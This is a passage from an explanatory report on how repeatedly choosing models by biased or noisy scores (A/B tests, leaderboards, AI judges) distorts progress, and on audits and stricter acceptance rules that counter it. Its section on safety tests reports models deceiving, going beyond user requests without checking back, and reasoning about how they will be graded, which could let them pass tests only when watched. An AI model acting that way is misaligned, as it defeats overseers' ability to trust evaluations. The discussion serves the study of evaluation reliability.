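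In tests of ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click gradually settled at a new level. The error from judging one change by its immediate effect therefore has a limit. On smartphones, the long-term effects were strong enough that Google cut the number of ads by about half over two years, and it reported that both users and the business benefited. The effects of changes to page layout were much harder to predict.

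A limited error from each launch can still add up if a company keeps launching such changes. Suppose each launch raises revenue by 5 percent at first, but users then gradually become 8 percent less likely to click. Revenue settles at 1.05 × 0.92 = 0.966 of its level before the launch, a loss of 3.4 percent. If the company waits for users to settle before each new test, the next test again shows a 5 percent gain. After ten launches, the measured gains compound to 63 percent, but actual revenue has fallen by 29 percent.

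No single test in this example would reveal the decline, because users in both groups have already learned to ignore ads. The harm from earlier launches affects both versions equally. Google reduced its ads after measuring the long-term effects, but Hohnhold and colleagues do not trace how it came to show so many. Their work therefore shows that the short-term metric is biased, but not that repeated selection caused the excess.

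Netflix's study is also relevant to bias, because the company often decides launches by a proxy metric, which responds faster or more clearly than the result it really wants, such as keeping subscribers for years. A proxy can mislead even when it is strongly correlated with that result. For example, people who use a service a lot are more likely to stay, but a change that increases use through clickbait may not make anyone stay longer.

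Chou and colleagues compared an old proxy with a new one on 123 past Netflix A/B tests of changes such as better recommendations. They estimated how much Netflix would have gained on its main business measure if each proxy had decided every test. The best-scoring rule chose the version with the largest gain on the new proxy if either proxy showed a significant improvement. They estimated that this rule would have produced about 33 percent more total gain than the old rule, although the evidence was not conclusive (p-values between 0.07 and 0.09). Netflix adopted the new rule.

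Taken at face value, that means the old rule had captured about three-quarters of the gain the new one would have. The faulty metric slowed progress without reversing it, as a bias proportional to the true slope does. The comparison also shows how noise can hide bias. The rule that accepted either proxy looked far better in the plain totals than one that used only the new proxy, but the two came out about equal with split users, probably in part because the old proxy's errors were more closely correlated with errors in the business measure.

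The Netflix totals can't show whether errors compound, because the method assumes that they don't. It treats the difference between two versions in one test as independent of what the company launched after other tests. Chou and colleagues think this is reasonable for many small changes to different parts of a service, planned far in advance, but acknowledge that it could fail if earlier launches radically affect later tests. The assumption fits much less well when checkpoints descend from one another, and the separate changes in the GPT-4o update apparently violated it.

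### Choosing which model to show on a leaderboard

Developers also choose between versions of a model by their scores on public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for the strength of each opponent.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers tested several versions privately and published the score of only one. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard. (Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also competes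 there.)

The paper estimates the benefit by simulating a family of models whose scores averaged 1,200 and recording the highest score as the number of versions grew. It reports a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. By the best-of-K factor, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points in the versions' scores, and the second implies about 27. The benefit thus depends almost entirely on how much the versions are assumed to differ.

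They also ran two small tests on the real leaderboard:

| Models submitted | Score of one | Score of the other | Models ranked between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1,052 | 1,069 | 4 |
| Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B | 1,059 | 1,097 | 9 |

The gap between the identical copies can only be noise. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 21 points either way. If those margins are 95 percent intervals, two identical models would typically differ by about 12 points, so a 17-point gap is not unusual. If the researchers had picked the two different versions in advance, noise alone would produce a gap as large as their 38 points only about 3 percent of the time. So at least part of that gap probably came from a real difference in how much voters liked the answers.

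LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain came from an arbitrary choice of spread, that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, and that any developer could test private versions under a policy public since March 2024. In LMArena's own simulation, luck added about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough check gives a similar result. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high.

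The operators also pointed out that new votes keep arriving after a release, and that these votes are independent of the earlier choice. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, the operators planned to mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. If the score still counted the original 3,000 votes, those new votes would reduce an 11-point boost to about 7 points, and later votes would shrink it further.

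Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, separates this luck from real differences between versions. It treats the real differences as acceptable, because a benchmark is partly meant to help developers find their best model. The operators have the stronger argument about noise. But whether the highest-scoring version is also the best depends on what voters reward, and fresh votes can't correct a preference that the voters share.

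The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the version of Llama 4 they listed was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (notice quoted in Willison, 2025). They added the publicly downloadable version to the leaderboard and tightened their policies.

Singh and colleagues also tested how much training on leaderboard data could raise a model's score without making the model better in general. They trained models on a fixed amount of data and increased the share from Chatbot Arena from zero to 70 percent. The win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, while other tasks showed limited benefit. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't establish a similar gain among human voters. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but a developer who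 uses such a test to choose checkpoints could still mistake familiarity with its prompts for general progress.

None of this evidence follows one developer's models through successive releases. The private versions competed side by side, and the study doesn't record whether Meta or Google built later models from the winners. A single round can inflate a score or favour a crowd-pleasing model, but whether that preference accumulates depends on how the developer builds and chooses later models.

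### Safety tests as launch gates

In April 2025, OpenAI used its tests for deception more to track progress than to block launches. By September 2026, deception could help stop a release. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned October debut because the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back. In November, the company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, along with its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Passing such tests is weaker evidence if a model recognises them. In one test of the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI planted an illegitimate shortcut in difficult hacking problems, and the model never tried to use it. But a critical essay, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, points out that in about half of the runs the model reasoned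 about how it would be graded. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Launching only models that pass could make such recognition more common, since a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass as easily as one that always behaves well. But neither this result nor the sequence of releases shows that selection has had this effect, because different training or greater general ability could also make models recognise tests more often. A better comparison would take many candidates from the same training procedure and check whether those that pass recognise tests more often than those that fail. If they did, comparing their behaviour in tests with their behaviour in ordinary use would help to show whether recognition had helped them pass.

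## How should a team choose an evaluation and check for drift?

A team that plans only a few rounds can usually rely on a precise score with a small bias. With many rounds it needs a less biased score or regular audits. Where nothing pulls the model back, the break-even derived earlier puts the switch at

T = (s/b)²

rounds, where b is the true quality that bias costs in each round and s is the typical amount by which noise raises or lowers it.

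Suppose a team can choose between an AI judge whose preference for long answers lowers quality by half a benchmark point a round, and a small panel of experts whose random errors move quality by two points a round. The two errors are equal after (2/0.5)² = 16 rounds, at eight points each. After four rounds, the judge's bias has lowered quality by two points, and the panel's noise has typically moved it by four. After 64 rounds, the bias has lowered quality by 32 points, and the noise has typically moved it by 16.

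The formula holds only if the panel's errors are independent from round to round. If they have a correlation of 0.5 from one round to the next, the break-even moves to about 47 rounds. The formula also requires that nothing corrects earlier errors. If each round removed a tenth of the existing error, both errors would level off at about 5 points, so the choice would hardly matter in the long run. Finally, noise must help as often as it hurts. When most candidates are worse than the incumbent, noise also lowers quality every round, as it did by 0.39 points a round in the earlier example, and the team should compare that loss directly with the loss from bias.

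A team can also change its evaluation along the way. Liu and Davanloo Tajbakhsh (2026), in *Stochastic Optimization Algorithms for Problems with Controllable Biased Oracles*, propose spending more computation on less biased gradients only when the bias starts to matter. At each step, their algorithm starts with a biased gradient that takes little computation, then computes less biased ones until the bias is at most 71 percent of the measured slope, and so can't account for all of it, or until the bias reaches a preset minimum. Early steps need less computation because slopes are steep far from the optimum, but the worst-case guarantee is no better than with a small bias throughout.

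The equivalent for checkpoints would be to rely on an AI judge while winners lead by clearly more than the judge's largest plausible bias, and to bring in experts when the leads shrink. The algorithm needs a known upper limit on the bias and a way to reduce the bias by spending more. More calls to the same judge won't reduce it, because every call has the same bias.

### Test the judge on close candidates

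If a team estimates b from the correlation between a judge's scores and human ones, the result will depend heavily on how different the tested models are. Suppose a judge's differential bias has a standard deviation of two points. Its scores correlate with true quality at 0.99 across a collection of old and new models whose quality has a standard deviation of 15 points, but at only 0.45 among this round's candidates, whose quality has a standard deviation of one point.

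In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) measured a similar gap when a judge chooses among answers to one prompt. GPT-5 graded four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. Its grades correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 after Landesberg removed the differences between prompts. Choosing the answer with the highest grade achieved 21 percent of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over a random choice.

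Most of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts. Some prompts drew good answers from every model and others drew poor ones, but recognising this difference doesn't help choose among four answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different grades, so two-thirds of the pairs tied. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers, the correlation rose to 0.82 and the captured improvement to 67 percent, although the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart.

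In a separate test of five judges, rescaling the grades without changing their order raised the overall correlation by about 23 percent on average. It had almost no effect on the choices, because the top answer stays the same. On 7,000 pairs of answers, GPT-5 captured 61 percent of the possible improvement when it compared the two answers directly and 21 percent when it graded them separately. But direct comparison did worse than separate grading in stricter tests that used four answers and counted all the compute.

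These figures don't carry over directly to checkpoints, because candidate checkpoints all answer the same prompts and differences between prompts cancel. Landesberg accepts that overall agreement can be the right measure for ranking whole models. But easy comparisons still inflate agreement, so a team should test its judge on candidates as close in quality as those it will compare.

The most direct test is to have experts score the same answers the judge scored from each of the round's candidates, then subtract the experts' score from the judge's for each candidate. If the difference is the same for every candidate, it is a constant offset. If it rises with answer length or agreeableness, selection will favor that trait.

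The team has to measure these errors separately for each candidate because, as Fiedler warns, a correction that works for one model may not work for another. Suppose two candidates each answer 70 percent of questions correctly, and the judge accepts 90 percent of the correct answers from both. It accepts 30 percent of the terse candidate's wrong answers but 40 percent of the wordy one's, so the raw scores are 72 and 75. Correcting both scores with the judge's error rates on the terse candidate gives 70 and 75, which widens the wordy candidate's false lead from three points to five.

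### Audit the whole path

Checking for drift over many rounds at once takes far less data than checking each round. Suppose bias makes the score overstate real progress by half a point a round. To detect this, the team runs an old and a new checkpoint on the same audit items and compares the real gain with the reported one. If an item is simply right or wrong, the difference between the checkpoints on that item is 1, 0 or −1. Its variance v is roughly the share of items on which they disagree, and the standard error of the average over n items is √(v/n). For a gap of δ to equal three standard errors, the audit needs

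n = 9v/δ²

items. In one round the gap is 0.005, and v might be 0.1. Over 20 rounds the gap is 0.10, and v might be 0.2, because the two checkpoints have had longer to diverge. (In Hu and Tang's experiments, v ranged from about 0.03 to 0.2.) That gives

- one round: 9 × 0.1 / 0.005² = 36,000 items
- 20 rounds: 9 × 0.2 / 0.10² = 180 items

If the team treats anything above two standard errors as a warning, an audit of this size will detect the gap about 84 percent of the time, assuming the reported gain has almost no noise of its own.

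Comparing the latest checkpoint directly with the first takes far fewer new items than auditing every round and adding up the results. Each audit has its own sampling error, so measuring the 20-round gap equally well would take 1,800 new items in each of the 20 audits, or 36,000 in all.

Waiting longer before an audit reduces the number of items it needs but lets damage build up. With a variance of 0.2, detecting the half-point bias would take 2,880 items after five rounds and 720 after ten. In the earlier example of a score that rewarded agreeableness and missed the harm it did, the score had risen by 7.3 points after five rounds and true quality by 2.8. If those were percentage points, an audit of about 900 items would have detected the gap in round 5, before true quality began to fall in round 13.

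A gap between the score and true quality doesn't by itself mean the model is getting worse, because the score can overstate real progress. The team also needs to check whether true quality is rising from one audit to the next.

The audit has to measure true quality. If the judge overrates long answers, 180 fresh prompts marked by the same judge will show the same inflated gain. Fresh items from a biased test show only how much of the gain was luck. Detecting bias requires a different source of marks, such as expert ratings, checks that code works, or users' eventual outcomes. The audit items also have to stay out of checkpoint selection. A team that goes back to an earlier checkpoint whenever an audit looks bad is selecting on the audit set, and needs new items for the next audit.

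Hu and Tang's audit checked for gains due to luck. In 151 runs with 16 selection questions, the reported gains after 19 rounds were 10.8 points too high on average, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 15.5 points. Scoring only the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average overestimate and cut the typical error to 5.7 points. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number the loop had already used on candidates.

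An error of 5.7 points is still nearly as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points. It is also close to the formula's prediction of √(0.2/64), or 5.6 points. Doubling the audit to 128 questions reduced the error to 4.4 points. When the loops used 256 selection questions, their own reports were off by only 4.7 points, while a 64-question audit was off by 6.7. If luck is the only concern, an audit much smaller than the selection set can therefore make the estimate worse.

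Hu and Tang also tried a correction that needs no extra questions. They used the loop's own data to estimate what share of each accepted gain was luck, then shrank the gain by that share. With 16 questions, this removed most of the average bias but left a typical error of 10.7 points. The correction could not detect luck that all the candidates had inherited from the incumbent.

### Stricter rules for accepting a candidate

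A stricter acceptance rule might prevent errors that an audit would find only afterward. In *PACE*, Shawn (2026) recommends a rule based on betting. The candidate and the incumbent answer the same questions, and the test uses only the questions that exactly one of them gets right. It starts with a stake of 1 and, at each of these questions, bets half of the current stake on the candidate. The stake is multiplied by 1.5 if the candidate is right and by 0.5 if it is wrong. The developer accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20, and rejects it if the questions run out first. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the average stake can't rise above 1, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5 percent. The developer can check the stake after every question without weakening this guarantee.

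Shawn compared PACE with greedy acceptance, which keeps any candidate that scores higher, on small Qwen models that revised their instructions using 40 selection questions. In one experiment, Shawn planted a single large improvement in each run. Greedy acceptance kept about three changes a run, 30 to 42 percent of which brought no real gain, while PACE kept only the planted improvement. In another experiment, with no large improvement to find, greedy acceptance still kept 13 to 21 changes a run, and the smallest model's score fell by 4.9 points. PACE accepted almost no changes, and scores barely fell. Each experiment had only three to five runs per setting.

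Hu and Tang's larger, pre-registered study was less encouraging. It compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules:

- A significance test accepts only a lead that would be unlikely to arise by chance.
- Select-then-confirm picks the winner on half the questions and requires it to beat the incumbent on the other half.
- A Bayesian threshold uses the gains and losses from a pilot run to estimate each candidate's true gain, and accepts the best one only if that estimate is positive.

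None of them beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 questions, the Bayesian threshold ended 2.1 points below it on average and select-then-confirm 1.6 points below, though both differences could be due to chance. On TREC, the question-sorting task, the significance test ended 7.4 points below greedy acceptance for one model size and 12.3 points below for the other. It accepted only three changes in 16 runs on that task, while greedy acceptance accepted 41.

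Stricter rules helped with single decisions on fresh questions. An average greedy decision with 16 questions lowered true accuracy by 0.47 points. The Bayesian threshold did 0.77 points better, mainly because it accepted changes in 8 percent of decisions instead of 44 percent. More than half of the changes it accepted were still harmful. PACE's rule also avoided the loss, but gained only 0.02 points per decision.

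If a rule misses a large early improvement, every later round lacks that improvement. When the questions stay the same, lock-in may also already make greedy acceptance fairly cautious. The planted improvement in Shawn's experiment was worth more than 50 points, so even a very strict rule could find it. When Shawn reduced it to about 18 points, PACE captured 14 of them.

Smaller gains are much harder to detect with PACE. At its published bet size, a candidate that wins 55 percent of the disagreements has less than a one-in-six chance of acceptance, however many questions the developer uses. If the models disagree on a fifth of the questions, that candidate is two percentage points better than the incumbent. A smaller bet would detect more of these gains but take longer to accept large ones.

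PACE limits the chance of accepting any one useless candidate, not the number accepted over a run, so a loop that tries 400 useless candidates could accept 20 on average. Hu and Tang add that the guarantee fails if the developer picks the best of several candidates before testing it, or reuses the same questions across rounds.

The rule also doesn't protect against bias because, as Shawn acknowledges, it can't certify what the selection set doesn't measure. If a judge prefers a wordy candidate in 80 percent of disagreements, PACE will typically accept the candidate within about 20 disagreements.

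*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SIREN, a method that corrects the score a developer reports after a search, but not the choice itself. SIREN takes a finished shortlist and a set of questions the search never used. It splits the full set of questions in half ten times. Each time, it uses the scores on one half to set each candidate's weight, then computes the weighted average of the candidates' scores on the other half.

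The tests of SIREN covered mathematics and law questions, with eleven language models and two search methods. Taking the highest score on the evaluation questions overestimated the reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, while SIREN's averages were within 0.2 points of it. For mathematics with random search, SIREN correctly showed whether tuning had improved the model in 42 of 44 cases, compared with 21 for the highest score.

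But the reference value uses SIREN's weighting, which favours SIREN in this comparison. At the published setting, a candidate that scores five points higher gets only about 5 percent more weight, so the weighted score is close to the shortlist's average. Part of the 1.0 to 3.1 points is therefore the winner's real advantage over the other candidates. A team that will launch the winner should measure the winner itself on unused questions. SIREN also can't detect a bias that the selection and evaluation questions share.

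### Correcting a cheap judge with a few trusted labels

Expert marks can expose bias, but they are expensive. Prediction-powered inference makes a small number of them go further by combining them with many marks from a cheap judge. The judge marks N answers, and experts also mark a random n of them. If f is the judge's mark and y the expert's, the estimate is

(1/N)Σf + (1/n)Σ(y − f)

where the first sum covers all N answers and the second covers the n that both marked. Suppose a judge accepts 75 percent of 10,000 answers. On 400 of them that experts also mark, the judge accepts 76 percent and the experts 71 percent. The judge is five points too generous, so the corrected score is 70 percent.

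This removes the judge's average bias, however large, if the experts are right and the answers they mark are a random sample. The number of expert marks it saves depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's and the experts' marks on individual answers. If judge marks are nearly free and the method weights them as well as possible, it reduces the number of expert marks needed for a given precision by a fraction ρ², which is a quarter when ρ is 0.5 and about half when ρ is 0.7.

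Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can reduce the number of expert marks needed by at most about half. A stronger judge can reduce it further, but developers of leading models rarely have one that is better than the model they are testing.

A simple case shows where the half comes from. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, and the judge accepts an answer when it would have given the same one. If the judge and the model are each right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, then

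ρ² = d²/(1 + d²), with d = 2a − 1

Since d can't exceed 1, ρ² can't exceed one half. The saving is 39 percent when both are right 90 percent of the time, but only 14 percent when both are right 70 percent of the time. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the savings were smaller than the theoretical limit.

If a judge tracked the experts well enough on the differences between two checkpoints to reduce the number of expert-marked items by 39 percent, the 20-round audit would need about 110 instead of 180. That may be too few for prediction-powered inference to work reliably. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared it with a rival method and used at least 200 expert labels, because both became unstable below that number. The tests estimated relationships between variables in text data rather than model scores, so 200 is only a rough guide.

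Some methods need no trusted labels. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) estimates the error rates of several imperfect measurements from how they agree and disagree. Their errors must be independent after the method accounts for features such as item difficulty. If independence is doubtful and a team can collect trusted labels, the paper recommends using them. Independence is doubtful for AI judges that share a preference for long answers, because they would agree with one another even when they were wrong.

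### Changing the judge or going back

Rotating between judges lets some of their biases cancel. Suppose all judges share a bias toward length that lowers quality by 0.3 points a round, and each also has its own bias, whose effect has a standard deviation of 0.4 points a round. Over 20 rounds with one judge, the shared bias lowers quality by six points, and the judge's own bias typically moves it by eight in either direction. If the team uses four judges for five rounds each, the typical effect of their own biases falls to four points, but the shared bias still lowers quality by six. Using all four judges in every round would give the same result for these biases but cost four times as much.

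Scores from a new judge also can't be compared directly with earlier scores. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warns that grades for single answers are likely to shift more than direct comparisons when the judge changes. The team therefore has to rescore the incumbent checkpoint with each new judge before comparing it with candidates. It also has to test each judge for differential bias, and a judge that passes may later become unsuitable. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, treat future-proofing and backward compatibility as separate requirements for fine-tuned judges.

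If an audit finds drift, the team has to replace the faulty score and decide which checkpoint to continue from. Restarting from the original model was the most robust option in Wolf and colleagues' experiments with retrained reward models, but it loses real improvements. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI instead kept a somewhat sycophantic version because it was better at mathematics and coding.

To see what the choice depends on, suppose the team in the agreeableness example finds the problem after 20 rounds, switches to an exact score and runs ten more. The table gives the final true quality, first if new candidates can become less agreeable and then if agreeableness can no longer change.

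| Checkpoint to continue from | Agreeableness can change | Agreeableness stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Round 20 | 18 | 14 |
| Round 10 | 16 | 15 |
| The original model | 10 | 10 |

If selection can still undo the harm, the latest checkpoint is the best place to start because it has the most skill. If it can't, the checkpoint from round 10 is slightly better. To find out, the team can run a few rounds from the latest checkpoint with the corrected score and use an audit to check whether the harmful trait recedes. The team can go back only if it has saved its earlier checkpoints and can audit them.
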